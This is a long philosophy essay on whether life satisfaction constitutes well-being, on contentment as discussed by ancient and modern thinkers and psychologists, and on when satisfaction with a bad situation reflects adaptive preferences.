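Plant rejects the life satisfaction theory on other grounds, and begins by asking what kind of theory it is. A theory of well-being has to identify which things are good for people and explain why. A life satisfaction theorist can't say that satisfaction is good because it feels good, because other pleasant feelings would then be good for the same reason and the theory would become hedonism. The theorist has to say instead that each person decides what makes her life go well, a view that Plant calls subjectivism. Desire theorists can give the same explanation, and Plant argues that one of their theories is identical to the life satisfaction theory.

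That theory comes from Parfit, who was asking which desires matter. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, he imagines that you meet a stranger with a disease that people believe is fatal, and you strongly want the stranger to be cured. The stranger later recovers, but you never meet again or hear about it. It is implausible that the recovery makes your life go better, so a desire theorist might count only desires about your own life.

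But even these desires can't simply be added up, as Parfit shows with a case called Addiction. Someone injects you with a drug, and from then on you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The desire isn't painful unless it goes unmet for an hour, and you have all the doses you will ever need. The injections give you no pleasure. If your well-being were the sum of your fulfilled desires, weighted by their strength, the addiction would make your life much better, because you would fulfil a powerful new desire every day. Most people would think it made their lives worse.

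Parfit's solution is to count only global desires, which concern your life as a whole or some part of it considered as a whole. The desire for this morning's dose is local. When you think about how you want your life to go, you don't want to be an addict, and the global desire theory counts that desire instead.

Plant argues that the life satisfaction theory and the global desire theory are equivalent, because to judge how my life is going, I have to form a view of how I want it to go and compare my actual life with that. Haybron distinguishes getting what you want from thinking that you are getting it. Plant replies that some desire theorists count only what people believe they are getting, while Sumner, by requiring people to be informed, makes well-being depend on more than their state of mind.

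Plant invites anyone who sees a difference between the two theories to set it out, and the cancer patient's case may show one. He presumably wants a life without cancer, which is as global as a desire can be. He knows he doesn't have one, yet he is satisfied. People can set their standard for a satisfactory life well below what they want, so how satisfied they are needn't match how far their global desires are fulfilled. The two theories coincide only if being satisfied means thinking that you have the life you want.

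### Can you decide to be well off?

Plant's main objections don't depend on that classification. Suppose you decided yesterday that all that matters is having studied some philosophy. You had, so you concluded that your life could not be going better. Today you decide that all that matters is being King of England. You aren't, so you conclude that your life could not be going worse. If your judgement determines how well your life is going, your well-being fell overnight from the highest possible level to the lowest, although only your opinion changed.

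Plant calls this the problem of whimsicality. The life satisfaction theory also seems to make well-being too easy to get. Instead of finding a better job or falling in love, you could just decide that your life is already perfect. Hedonism avoids this problem because deciding to be happy doesn't make you feel happy. Objective list theories avoid it too, because hoping to have knowledge doesn't give you any. So does a theory based on what you would want if you were fully informed and had time to deliberate, since those desires don't change from day to day. But that theory seems to imply that counting blades of grass would be good for the man in John Rawls's example, whose fully rational desire is to count them.

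Philosophers can test the life satisfaction theory with an invented philosopher, even though real people aren't so fickle, just as they test hedonism with an experience machine that nobody has built. And if the theory were true, people would have good reason to be fickle. Plant compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is worth it in case God exists. Even someone who doubts the theory might as well decide that their life is going perfectly, since doing so takes almost no effort.

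The theorist could instead restrict which judgements count. Plant distinguishes procedural conditions, which concern how people reach their verdicts, from substantive ones, which concern what they may value. A substantive condition would give up subjectivism, because people would have authority only if they gave approved answers. Procedural conditions are easier to defend, because a person can be the authority on her life without being exempt from logic. Plant is willing to treat Sumner's requirements of information and autonomy in the same way. But procedural conditions don't solve the problem, since an informed and autonomous person could still decide that her life is going well because Paris is the capital of France.

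Plant has two objections to requiring that a person sincerely believe in the standard by which she judges her life. First, someone could sincerely believe that her life goes well if and only if Paris is the capital of France, and this hardly makes it true. Second, the requirement makes people's well-being depend on beliefs they wish they didn't have. Plant describes a gay man from a devout family who wants to shake the conviction that his relationships are wrong but can't. He seems to be someone who should be able to conclude that his life is going well, but under this requirement it is going badly. And if beliefs he can't control determine his well-being, it isn't clear in what sense he is the authority on it.

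A sincerity condition helps the theory more than Plant allows, though. People can't usually make themselves believe things by deciding to, so the condition stops them from getting a perfect life just by deciding to be satisfied. Sumner's account of satisfaction also requires a feeling of fulfilment, which rules this out too. Plant might answer that appealing to feelings leads back to hedonism. But Hawkins suggests that feelings contain assessments of their own, and if so, a person's sense of fulfilment can be part of her verdict as well as a pleasant sensation. A theorist could also require a stable disposition to be satisfied, as Benditt did for happiness, which would exclude the man who wants to be king for a day.

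None of this helps with a person who sincerely and permanently comes to value something pointless. Plant adapts a question from Plato and asks whether my life is going well because I judge that it is, or whether I judge that it is because it really is going well. People normally think they do the second. Someone who wonders whether she has wasted her twenties is trying to find something out, and it would be odd to tell her that whatever she concludes will be correct. This is a better reason to reject the theory than the example of the philosopher who suddenly wants to be king.

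### Infants and animals

The theory also has trouble with creatures that can't judge their lives. If an owner sets fire to his dog to keep warm, the dog howls in agony, but it presumably has no opinion of its life as a whole to revise. If well-being consists in such opinions, burning the dog doesn't make it worse off. The same problem arises for infants and some people with severe cognitive disabilities.

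Sumner never accepted this conclusion. According to Petersen, the requirements of information and autonomy apply only to creatures that can meet them. Simpler creatures need only be able to experience their lives as agreeable or disagreeable, so any creature that can feel pleasure or pain has a level of well-being. Plant objects that feeling pain isn't the same as evaluating a life, so Sumner has introduced a second theory for animals and infants without acknowledging it.

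Plant considers several replies. The first is that all sentient creatures do evaluate their lives. This seems to require some sense of self, and most animals can't recognise themselves in a mirror. Great apes, dolphins and elephants have passed this test, but giant pandas and sea lions have failed it. The second is to ask how the dog *would* judge its life if it could. But the judge would then be an imaginary, cleverer dog, and we could equally ask whether Mount Everest is satisfied with being the tallest mountain. A theorist could also accept that dogs have no well-being, but this would require very strong independent grounds for the theory, which Plant doesn't think exist.

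The most natural solution is a hybrid theory, in which happiness is good for every sentient creature and satisfaction is an additional good for those who can evaluate their lives. Plant thinks a subjectivist can't coherently accept this, because if pleasure is good for people whether or not they judge it to be, they aren't the authorities on their own well-being.

In the 1992 article, Sumner separates pain from suffering. Some lobotomy patients report that they still feel pain but no longer mind it, whereas nobody can suffer without minding. The dog minds being on fire, so a subjectivist can perhaps say that its own attitude makes it worse off, even though this isn't an attitude to its life as a whole. But adults mind things in this way too, and it would be strange if their suffering stopped affecting their well-being in its own right once they learned to evaluate their lives. Extending the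 theory to dogs therefore makes life satisfaction only one of the attitudes that matter to an adult's well-being.

### Satisfaction as a part of well-being, or a sign of it

Many people who reject Sumner's theory would still say that satisfaction is part of well-being, along with other things such as pleasure and friendship. The objection about infants and animals doesn't affect this weaker claim, since they can have the other things. The objection about whimsicality has less force too, because if satisfaction makes up a tenth of well-being, the man who suddenly wants to be king loses at most a tenth of his. Most people would agree that someone bitterly disappointed with his life is somewhat worse off for it, even if his reason is silly. It is also easier to say that satisfaction based on a false belief is worth less, because the person's judgement no longer settles how well his life is going.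 But the weaker claim needs a new argument, since the original reason for valuing satisfaction was the person's authority to judge his own life.

Haybron's objection is harder to answer. If satisfaction is good in itself, a woman who lowers her standard from seven to four becomes better off even if nothing else in her life changes. That is believable if she is calmer and stops lying awake over her career, but then she has gained peace of mind, and it isn't obvious that judging her life favourably adds anything further.

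Satisfaction might instead matter only as evidence of well-being. Heathwood points out that something can be good for us only as a sign of something else, as a negative medical test is good because it indicates health. Plant accepts that satisfaction scores probably indicate something important about well-being, and recommends using them for now while looking for better measures. The cases of the would-be king and the burning dog don't count against using satisfaction as evidence. Deceived partners are a bigger problem because their ratings may be too high, but they would distort a comparison between two groups only if one group contained many more of them.

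Differences in standards could distort such comparisons badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares self-reports to cheap thermometers, which may give the wrong temperatures and still show that Minnesota is colder than Florida. But the comparison fails if the thermometers in one state all read too high. In Haybron's example, the reports from one country are all too high, and the cancer patient's standards changed between one report and the next. So satisfaction is stronger evidence that people with jobs are doing better than their unemployed neighbours, who probably have similar standards, than that a man is doing better since he fell ill.

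## Is it good to be content with an imperfect life?

A person can become more satisfied just by lowering her standards, so greater satisfaction is poor evidence that she is better off. Yet Stoics, Epicureans, Buddhists and yogis advised people to want less, and promised that this would make them better off. Critics such as John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Nietzsche worried that people who learn to want little will put up with lives they ought to improve.

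### Stoics and Epicureans

Epictetus, a Stoic philosopher who had been a slave, begins the *Handbook* by separating the things that are up to us, such as our opinions and desires, from those that aren't, such as our bodies, property and reputations. Someone who badly wants a good reputation depends on other people for it, so she will fear and resent them. Nobody can stop someone who only wants to act honestly. Epictetus concludes that we should wish for events to happen as they do, rather than wish for them to suit us.

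The Stoics didn't mean this as advice to give up, though it can sound that way. In Cicero's *On Ends*, the Stoic speaker compares a good person to an archer who does everything he can to hit the target. Strictly speaking, his aim is to shoot as well as he can, because a gust of wind could still carry the arrow off. In the same way, a Stoic can apply for a better job and prepare hard for the interview. She would prefer to get the job, but her contentment depends only on having done her part. Seneca advised Nero, and Marcus Aurelius ruled the Roman Empire, so Stoicism evidently didn't keep people out of public life.

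The advice is most convincing where worrying about the outcome does no good, but less convincing as an account of what matters. The Stoics held that only virtue is good, and that people may reasonably prefer health, wealth and family but don't need them to live well. Epictetus advises parents to remind themselves, when they kiss a child, that the child is mortal, so that they won't be distressed if it dies. Most parents would say that they had lost something good, even if they accepted that grief changes nothing, and that a mother who cared only about having nursed her child well had misunderstood what the nursing was for.

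It is also hard to say what is up to us. Jayamma can't raise her own wages at the brick kiln, so a Stoic might advise her not to mind them. But she and the other women there might be able to raise them together. A Stoic can reply that joining the others is up to her, and that she should join them if their cause is just. That is a good reply once a campaign exists, but nobody will start one if every woman at the kiln has already concluded that wages are beyond her control.

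Epicurus asked what a person needs rather than what she controls. The *Letter to Menoeceus* distinguishes natural desires from empty ones, and says that only some natural desires are necessary, such as the desire for food but not for a particular delicacy. Empty desires, such as the desire for fame, have no limit. Necessary desires are easy to satisfy, and Epicurus thought that once hunger is gone, a finer meal varies the pleasure without increasing it. Someone who needs only plain food, shelter and friends can therefore have as much pleasure as anyone, with much less to fear.

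The argument against empty desires doesn't depend on the claim that a good dinner adds nothing to a full stomach, which few people today would accept. A desire with no limit can't lead to contentment however much a person gets. Epicurus recommended being able to live on little, not always doing so, and thought that the people who enjoy luxury most are those who need it least. Epicureans could go on seeking friendship, philosophy and safety, but they mostly stayed out of politics, so they would probably have been less help to Jayamma than the Stoics.

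### Buddhist and yogic contentment

Buddhists trace suffering to craving. When a person gets what she craves, she either loses it, because nothing lasts, or starts to crave something else. The *Dhammapada*, an early collection of the Buddha's sayings, calls contentment the greatest wealth, and monks are supposed to be content with whatever robe, food and lodging they receive.

But in another early text, the *Anguttara Nikaya*, the Buddha attributes his awakening partly to *not* being content with the good qualities he already had, and to never slackening his efforts. The advice about robes means that monks should be easily satisfied with their possessions, but they should still keep trying to improve their character and their meditation.

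In Indian philosophy the usual word for contentment is *santosha*. Patanjali's *Yoga Sutras* list it as one of five observances, along with austerity and study, and say it brings unsurpassed happiness. A traditional commentary describes a mind that stays satisfied through profit and loss, or fame and contempt. In practice, this means doing one's best and accepting the result, much like Cicero's archer. A verse work traditionally attributed to the philosopher Shankara adds that contentment frees people from fear and manipulation. A contented person will sleep on a riverbank or in a wood, so nobody can threaten them with the loss of a house.

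Scholars have asked whether the ideal of freedom from desire defeats itself, since wanting to be free of desire is also a desire. One answer is that the ideal excludes only craving, which grows when fed, and permits people to deliberately pursue what they need. Hindu texts also approve of seeking wealth and pleasure, as long as this doesn't come at the expense of morality. On this reading, a yogi could ask for higher wages and remain content if her employer refused. The case is harder if her employer refuses every year for a bad reason, and her calm makes it easier to keep refusing.

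### Mill on the satisfied fool

In the second chapter of *Utilitarianism*, Mill accuses people of confusing happiness with content. Lee (2004) summarises the distinction in *Happiness vs. Contentment*. A person is content to the extent that she has no unsatisfied desires, and happy to the extent that she has pleasures and is free from pain. Pleasures of the higher faculties count for much more than bodily ones. A person can therefore become content either by getting what she wants or by wanting very little, and wanting very little needn't bring her much pleasure.

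Mill argues that creatures with low capacities for enjoyment have the best chance of being fully satisfied, but that it is still better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. He relies on the judgment of people who know both kinds of life. Hardly anyone who can enjoy the higher pleasures, he says, would agree to become a fool, even if they believed the fool was more satisfied with his lot. Mill thinks the fool disagrees only because he knows just one side of the question.

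One could reply that Socrates doesn't know what it is like to be a fool, or that pride makes him refuse the exchange. But even if Mill is right, it follows only that we shouldn't give up our higher faculties to become content, not that Socrates is better off dissatisfied than satisfied. Mill doesn't think that either. He says a person of high capacities will find any available happiness imperfect, but can learn to bear the imperfections. He even says that, as the world stands, being able to do without happiness gives people the best chance of reaching what happiness they can, and he mentions the Stoics with approval.

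*Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) is more explicit about which kind of contentment Mill admired: the ability to do cheerfully without what can't be had, and to give up lesser things willingly for greater ones. He did not admire a contented family with no ambition to improve themselves or do anything for their neighbours. The objection is therefore to people who are content because they have never developed the capacity to want anything better, or never think about anyone else. It doesn't apply to someone who knows what she is missing and has decided she can live without it.

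### Nietzsche and the idle life

According to Carson in *Happiness, Contentment*, few philosophers attach much value to contentment, and Nietzsche held that it is incompatible with a good life. In *The Antichrist*, Nietzsche wants "not contentment but more power". *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* describes the "last man", who avoids strain, looks after his health, has his little pleasures and believes he has invented happiness. Nietzsche finds him contemptible because he can no longer feel contempt for himself, and so will never try to become anything more. Nietzsche thought that great people had grown through suffering and being hard on themselves.

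This argument applies at best to the few people whose discontent leads to something great. Most discontented people just have a worse time. Even those whose discontent drives an achievement may be worse off for it. *Be Good and Enjoy* (Columbia University Press) considers Martin Luther King Jr. If King had been deeply dissatisfied with his life, which the book doubts, he would have sacrificed his own interest for other people's. We would be grateful to him, but we wouldn't conclude that the dissatisfaction had been good for him. The book also holds that people can pursue their most cherished ambitions and still be satisfied with whatever they achieve.

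Nietzsche's attitude to contentment was also more complicated than his remarks about the last man suggest. Ansell-Pearson (2017), in *Guest Editor's Introduction*, points out that Nietzsche wanted to revive the teaching of Epicurus, whose way of doing philosophy he called "heroic-idyllic". In *Ecce Homo*, Nietzsche's formula for human greatness is to want nothing to be different, not even the suffering, which is close to contentment as most people would define it. He did despise the comfort of people who have never wanted anything difficult.

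Some recent philosophers have a similar complaint about quiet lives. *The Variety of Good Lives* (Blog of the APA, 2018) describes Leslie, who cares about other people, treats them with respect, and has found contentment without anxiety or disappointment. On Susan Wolf's view, Leslie's life lacks meaning unless Leslie is actively engaged in projects of worth. In Neera Badhwar's terms, it might be a wasted life or even a failure.

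This seems much too harsh. Leslie isn't the last man, because treating people well takes effort and is worth doing. Leslie's life may be better with a worthwhile project, but Leslie could agree with that and still be content.

### Frankfurt on having enough

In *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argues that what matters morally about money is whether everyone has enough, not whether everyone has the same. Whether someone has enough depends on whether she is content, or could reasonably be content. Davies explains in *What Do 'Humans' Need?* (2023) that a contented person can think having more would be better, but she takes no "active interest" in getting it. Davies gives the example of someone who is content with a vegetarian diet because she grew up with it. She knows she would enjoy meat if someone gave it to her, perhaps more than what she eats now, but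 she doesn't look for it. Frankfurt's contented person can even be satisfied "with the amount of satisfaction he already has".

Davies distinguishes two answers to the question of why someone might not seek more when more would be better. The first is that the search would be more trouble than it is worth, as when a house-hunter takes a good flat to avoid another month of viewings. Philosophers call this instrumental satisficing, and it isn't strange. The second is pure satisficing, which means stopping at a satisfactory level even though going on would have no downside. Many people think this is irrational, and Davies reads Frankfurt's account as a form of it.

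Frankfurt only needs the contented person not to *seek* improvements. The charge would be fair if she refused, for no reason, an improvement that took no effort to accept. But there are always more possible improvements to a life than anyone could attend to, and a person who isn't looking for a better kettle hasn't made a mistake, even if the next shop sells one. A critic could say that she is saving her attention, so she is only satisficing instrumentally after all. Perhaps so, but she hasn't calculated that and just isn't interested in kettles.

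A person can also be content in this sense with only part of their life. On Frankfurt's account, a man can have enough money and still be wretched, provided that more money wouldn't relieve what makes him wretched. His lack of interest in a pay rise therefore doesn't show that he is content with his life.

Davies points out that the instrumental kind of contentment is a poor basis for deciding what people are owed. Someone may be content with her position because trying to improve it is too risky, even though other people could reduce the risk. Suppose Jayamma doesn't want to ask for a promotion because the foreman dismisses women who ask. Her contentment is sensible, but it doesn't justify letting him continue. The philosopher Robert Huseby requires people to be content *for good reason*, which excludes contentment that results from manipulation. Davies agrees that such causes can disqualify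 contentment, and adds that even genuine contentment weakens a person's claim to more in only one respect, so a contented worker may still be entitled to equal pay on other grounds.

### Calhoun on expectations

Frankfurt explains what it is to treat something as enough, but not why a person should set that threshold at one level rather than another. Cheshire Calhoun addresses that question in *On Being Content with Imperfection* (2017). Calhoun argues that whether we find our condition good enough depends on our expectations, and that we could often reasonably have set them differently.

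Suppose it rains for half of your week by the sea. You could compare the holiday with the photographs in the brochure, with the usual April weather there, or with the week you would have had at work. None of these comparisons involves a false belief, and none is obviously the right one. You will be discontented if you compare the holiday with the brochure, but probably not if you compare it with a week at work.

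Haybron used this freedom to argue against treating satisfaction as a measure of well-being, while Calhoun uses it to explain how contentment can reflect well on a person. If the facts force neither contentment nor discontent, then a person who is always discontented, wherever she is, can't put all of it down to the facts. She keeps choosing the comparison that makes the present look worst, and so she misses what is good in it. Calhoun argues that chronic discontent can therefore be a failure of appreciation, like that of a concertgoer who notices only the wrong notes, which are real, and misses most of the concert.

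McPherson (2024) defends contentment on related grounds, as a virtue that limits our urge to choose and control things. McPherson grants that choosing and controlling are a necessary part of human life, but thinks accepting and appreciating should come first. One reason is that we have to respond to what is already valuable in the world before we can know what to change and what to leave alone. Another is that our efforts will never make the world perfect, so we need a way to be at home in an imperfect one.

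The obvious worry is that a person can always find a comparison that makes her situation look good. A woman whose husband hits her less often than the neighbour hits his wife could be content by that comparison, but nobody should accuse her of failing to appreciate what she has if she isn't. Calhoun's argument applies only to expectations that a person could *reasonably* have set lower, and it isn't reasonable to expect some violence or unequal pay. A person can also appreciate one thing while being discontented with another. Jayamma could enjoy her friends' company at the kiln and still be angry about the wages.

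### What contented people are like

Mill and Nietzsche expected contented people to stop developing, while the Stoics and Buddhists expected them to suffer less. Psychologists have recently begun to study contentment separately from happiness, though most of their evidence comes from asking people how they feel.

A team of psychologists ran six studies in the United States, beginning with whether people see contentment as a distinct emotion. In the first study, 614 people rated how similar pairs of emotions were, and contentment fell into a group of calm, pleasant emotions, separate from happiness. In the second, 580 people rated four emotions from −5 to 5. Contentment scored −1.81 for how energising it was, while happiness scored 2.00. Contentment scored 1.08 for how much it involves needing to acquire more, while happiness scored 2.48. In the third, 41 people wrote short stories about their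 own emotions, and two readers guessed which emotion each story described. Both readers correctly identified the emotion in 76% of the contentment stories, but only 29% of the happiness stories.

In the next two studies, of 227 and 245 people, those who tended to feel content were more satisfied with their lives and accepted themselves more, even after the researchers allowed for how prone they were to joy, pride and other positive emotions. These results are correlational, and some of the overlap is probably due to questionnaires about contentment and life satisfaction containing fairly similar questions. Contentment did not help to predict people's scores for autonomy or personal growth, two scores that would have interested Mill. This result doesn't show that contentment either stunts people or helps them grow.

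In the sixth study, the psychologists randomly assigned 300 students to write about a time they had felt content, proud or joyful. The students who wrote about contentment then rated their satisfaction with life at 4.86 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.46 for pride and 4.36 for joy. Random assignment makes it likely that the writing task caused the difference. But no group wrote about a neutral topic, so recalling moments of pride or joy may have made ordinary life look dull by comparison. The students also gave their ratings straight after writing, so the experiment can't show whether a contented disposition improves people's lives over the years.

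*The Association Between Contentment and Depressive Symptoms* (Yan, Eckland and Berenbaum, 2026) provides better evidence about longer periods. The study followed three groups of Americans. The first was 27,947 mostly older adults, who answered questions every four years. The other two groups kept diaries, 782 adults for eight days and 278 college students for a week. The researchers compared each person with their own usual level, so that stable differences between people, such as temperament, couldn't explain the results. They also allowed for how calm and cheerful people felt.

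In the two adult groups, people who were less content than usual had more depressive symptoms later, four years later in one group and the next day in the other. The effects were small, with a fall of one standard deviation in contentment predicting a rise of roughly 0.05 standard deviations in symptoms. Among the students, contentment didn't predict symptoms the next day. Depressive symptoms didn't predict later contentment in any group, which counts against the idea that low contentment is simply an after-effect of depression. But contentment wasn't randomly assigned, so something else could cause both changes. Losing a job, for example, could make someone discontented that evening and hopeless the next day.

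Contented people do not seem to try less hard than others. In a sample of 154 students, *Contentment and tranquility* (2019) found that those who felt more content did more activities involving mastery, whereas those who felt more tranquil did fewer. Cordaro, Bradley and colleagues (2021), in *The Development of the Positive Emotion Assessment of Contentment Experience (PEACE) Scale*, found that contented people were less materialistic and less greedy, but also more conscientious. These findings are also correlations, however, and mastery could easily be the cause of contentment, since people often feel content because they have just finished something difficult.

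The best evidence for the critics comes from research on life satisfaction. *The Optimum Level of Well-Being* (Oishi, Diener and Lucas, 2007) compared the most satisfied people with those just below them, using a large international survey and several studies that followed people over time. The most satisfied people did best in close relationships and volunteering, while slightly less satisfied people did best in income, education and political participation.

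A little dissatisfaction may well push people to study longer and earn more. But the most satisfied people might earn less because they care less about money, in which case they haven't failed at anything they were trying to do. The findings are correlational, and following people over time only helps to establish which came first. They also don't support Nietzsche's stronger claim, because the people with the highest incomes were still well satisfied with their lives. The result for political participation is more worrying, because people who think their own lives are nearly perfect may not notice how much is wrong with other people's.

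### Telling contentment from complacency and resignation

Three violinists have each played in the same provincial orchestra for twenty years. Anna is content, Boris is resigned and Clara is complacent. All three would rate their lives 8 out of 10, and none of them is looking for another job, so an observer could not tell which was which from a survey or from their behaviour.

Suppose a better orchestra invites both Anna and Boris to audition, and neither would have to give up anything to move. Boris stopped applying after a run of rejections and has told everyone since that he prefers small towns. He would start practising that same day, because he had always wanted the job and had only stopped expecting to get it. Anna might audition too, because a contented person can agree that something else would be better. But if the orchestra then withdrew the invitations, Boris would be crushed,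 while Anna would go back to her old seat much as before.

Clara might not bother to audition, so the invitation doesn't distinguish her from Anna, but a recording of last night's concert might. Anna has always known that she struggles with fast passages, and hearing them again doesn't change her mind about her life. Clara believes that she plays as well as she ever did, and on the recording she is flat throughout. If she responds by practising, she was misinformed about her playing and not really complacent, but if she blames the microphone, she is complacent. It also matters that the audience has to listen to her, because complacent people are often content with faults that other people have to put up with.

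Contentment differs from resignation and complacency in whether a person would still accept her life if she had a real chance of something better, and if she saw clearly what is wrong with it, including any harm to other people. A contented person would accept it in both cases. Someone who is merely resigned would stop accepting it once she had a real chance of something better. Complacency depends on not looking at what is wrong, so a complacent person who sees the facts either changes her mind or finds a reason to ignore them.

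Jayamma accepted her wages because she believed they would never change, so by this test she was probably resigned. Only a real offer of equal pay could settle the question, and even then a single refusal would prove little, because someone who has been resigned for thirty years may turn down a good offer out of fear or habit. A change of priorities doesn't show that someone is resigned either. A person who adapts to an illness may come to value different things, and go on valuing them while fully aware of her situation.

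The test can also pass someone it shouldn't. The girl in Hawkins's example, whose loving parents raise her to serve men, might meet women who live differently, hear exactly what she has missed, and sincerely say that her own life is enough. If her contentment is still suspect, the reason must be how she became content. In particular, it would matter whether she chose to adjust her desires or they changed through causes she never noticed, a distinction Jon Elster draws.

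## When should we distrust satisfaction with a bad situation?

In La Fontaine's version of an old fable, a starving fox sees ripe grapes on a high trellis. He wants to eat them but can't reach them, so he says they are too green. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster uses the fox to raise a problem for utilitarians who judge policies by how far people get what they want. If someone fences off the vine, the fox loses nothing by that measure, because he doesn't want the grapes. But he thinks they are too green only because he can't reach them, so his opinion hardly justifies the fence.

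Elster uses the term "adaptive preferences" for wants like the fox's, which change through a causal process that the fox doesn't notice. He contrasts this with character planning, in which a person knows what she can't have and deliberately reshapes her wants to fit. A second fox might admit that the grapes look delicious, decide that longing for them is making him unhappy, and cultivate a taste for blackberries. Both foxes end up satisfied without grapes, but Elster objects only to how the first one became satisfied. The unnoticed process also tends to go further than it needs to. The first fox now despises grapes, when it would have been enough to stop wanting them.

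The economist Amartya Sen also worried about measuring how poor people are doing. Begon's *Disability, Rationality, and Justice* quotes his description of the hopeless beggar, the dominated housewife and the hardened unemployed, who "take pleasures in the small mercies" and suppress intense suffering to survive. If they have learned to want little, a measure based on pleasure or fulfilled desire will understate what they lack. Suppose a clerk loses his job and his satisfaction falls from 8 to 4, while a man who has begged all his life reports 6. A government that helped the least satisfied first would help the clerk before the beggar.

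As Begon points out, the people in Sen's examples aren't much like the fox. The fox is fooling himself, but many of the people Sen describes know very well that they are suffering and work hard not to dwell on it. The term "adaptive preference" now covers both, which is one reason philosophers disagree about what is wrong with such preferences.

### Four diagnoses of one case

Suppose Jayamma wanted a promotion at twenty, then learned that the kiln where she works promotes only men. At forty she says she wouldn't take the better job because it is dull. She has learned nothing new about the job since she was twenty, and it doesn't occur to her that the rule might have influenced her opinion.

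Elster would say that her preference isn't autonomous. But Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, objects that Elster defines autonomous desires only as those left over once we exclude desires formed by faulty processes like the fox's. That makes the explanation circular. An unconscious origin isn't enough to show that a desire lacks autonomy, because hunger and sleepiness also arise without our planning them. Nor does a person's approval of her own desires show that they are autonomous. A housewife may not want to wash the dishes and may also want to be rid of that disobedient wish, but the second desire may be the one her upbringing has distorted.

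Colburn's solution is that a preference lacks autonomy when the thing that explains it would no longer explain it if the person knew about it. Suppose a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, too briefly for anyone to notice, and the audience comes out wanting ice cream. People who learn of the trick may still want some, but they will need another reason, such as the heat. Likewise, Jayamma hasn't decided for herself what is worth wanting, because she couldn't go on rejecting the job as dull if she realised that the rule was her only reason for thinking so.

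Another view is that Jayamma's mistake is one of reasoning. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (Eftekhari, 2020) gives the example of a driver with a long commute who cares more about fuel efficiency than about an elegant interior. If she can't get the efficient car, she has a reason to buy the elegant one, but not to decide that efficiency matters less, since her commute is just as long. Similarly, the rule gives Jayamma a reason to stop applying for the job, but not to think it dull.

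Nussbaum is more concerned with what Jayamma has learned to do without. Adaptation can be harmless. Children who wish they could fly get over it, and Nussbaum thinks they are better off. But being able to seek work on equal terms with others is on her list of central capabilities. She holds that some existing preferences are bad bases for social policy, and a preference that would help keep the kiln's rule in place is presumably one of them.

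The philosopher Serene Khader's definition of an adaptive preference has three parts, according to a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of her 2011 book. The preference is inconsistent with basic flourishing; the person formed it under conditions that don't favour basic flourishing; and we believe she might change it if she examined it and her conditions improved. Jayamma's preference probably meets this definition if her lower wage means that she can't afford treatment for her back. If she is healthy, well fed and among friends, it may not, however unjust the rule is, because the definition concerns only basic flourishing.

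All four diagnoses could apply to this Jayamma, but with small changes to her story, only some would. Suppose that at twenty-five she grew tired of minding about the promotion and made herself stop, though she still thinks it is the better job. Colburn and Eftekhari would now find nothing wrong with her preference. Nussbaum's objection is as strong as before, because Jayamma still lacks the same thing, and Khader's definition doesn't depend on whether the change was deliberate.

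Or suppose the kiln does promote women, but the foreman has spent years hinting that Jayamma is bad with figures, and she has lost interest in the job without knowing why. Begon describes a woman who gives up science in this way because of a sexist teacher. On Colburn's account, this Jayamma hasn't decided for herself, because she would reject the foreman's opinion if she saw how it had affected her. But she hasn't made the mistake Eftekhari describes, since the job was always available.

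The case is hardest if Jayamma believes that men should be in charge at work, and all her other opinions about women fit with this. Begon argues that her preference would then pass Colburn's test, because Jayamma can say exactly why she doesn't want the promotion and would stand by the reason. Colburn could reply that Jayamma's upbringing worked like brainwashing, but would then have to distinguish indoctrination from ordinary upbringing, which is the problem Hawkins raised for Sumner's autonomy condition. Nussbaum can avoid that problem, but has to defend the list to a woman who rejects part of it.

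Begon suggests asking separately whether a preference is a good guide to a person's own interests and whether it is a good guide to what others owe her. These diagnoses don't separate the two questions. A disabled student might decide against university because the ones she could attend are inaccessible and unwelcoming. Her decision is sensible and a good guide to her interests as things stand, but it doesn't show that the universities are treating her fairly. Conversely, a deaf person might prefer a life without music because of some influence she would reject if she knew of it. Her preference may be a poor guide to her interests, but Begon doesn't think the state owes her music if she can enjoy other arts.

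This settles much of the dispute. Colburn and Eftekhari give reasons to doubt whether Jayamma's preference reflects her own interests, but those reasons no longer apply if she adapted deliberately. She would still be owed equal treatment. Objective list theorists and their critics would still disagree, as they long have, about whether she is also worse off without equal treatment if she sincerely doesn't mind.

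### Bearing a bad situation and adapting to it

Breakey (2010), in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, argues that many of the critics' examples aren't changed preferences. Nussbaum's article also describes Vasanti, who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but "part of women's lot in life". She never came to prefer it, but she had learned that nothing she did would help, or that her wishes didn't count, which Breakey calls resignation. A utilitarian who asked her would have found that she wanted the abuse to stop, and could have given that wish full weight while rejecting her belief that it didn't matter.

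This is a good defence of counting people's desires, but it doesn't help anyone who relies on ratings of satisfaction. If an interviewer had asked Vasanti to rate her life, she might have said 6, because she had stopped comparing her marriage with a non-violent one. The interviewer would have learned much more by asking whether she wanted her husband to stop being violent.

Breakey thinks that one kind of adaptation deserves respect, and calls it Hellenistic adaptation, after the Stoics and Epicureans. A person adapts in this way when she stops wanting something because she is unlikely to get it and wanting it makes her unhappy. She doesn't have to think any worse of it. Someone getting over a former lover may burn the photographs and force herself to leave the house, without deciding that he was never any good. The fox who can't reach the grapes, by contrast, decides without evidence that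 they are sour.

In Breakey's view, this kind of adaptation can be largely unconscious, as long as the person is aware on some level that she isn't getting what she wants. That seems right, and Colburn could agree. A woman who discovers that she stopped pining because it was hopeless will probably be relieved, so the explanation can hold even if she knows it. Breakey also suggests that we may be able to learn what people need from the limits of adaptation. If people respond to powerlessness by giving up but still want some control over their lives, then some control is probably a need.

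According to Breakey, the philosopher Donald Bruckner counts an adaptive preference as rational if the person would endorse it after examining it. How she acquired the preference doesn't by itself determine whether it is rational. Breakey's example is Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her. As an adult, she loves the game, and it would be perverse to stop her playing because of what her parents did.

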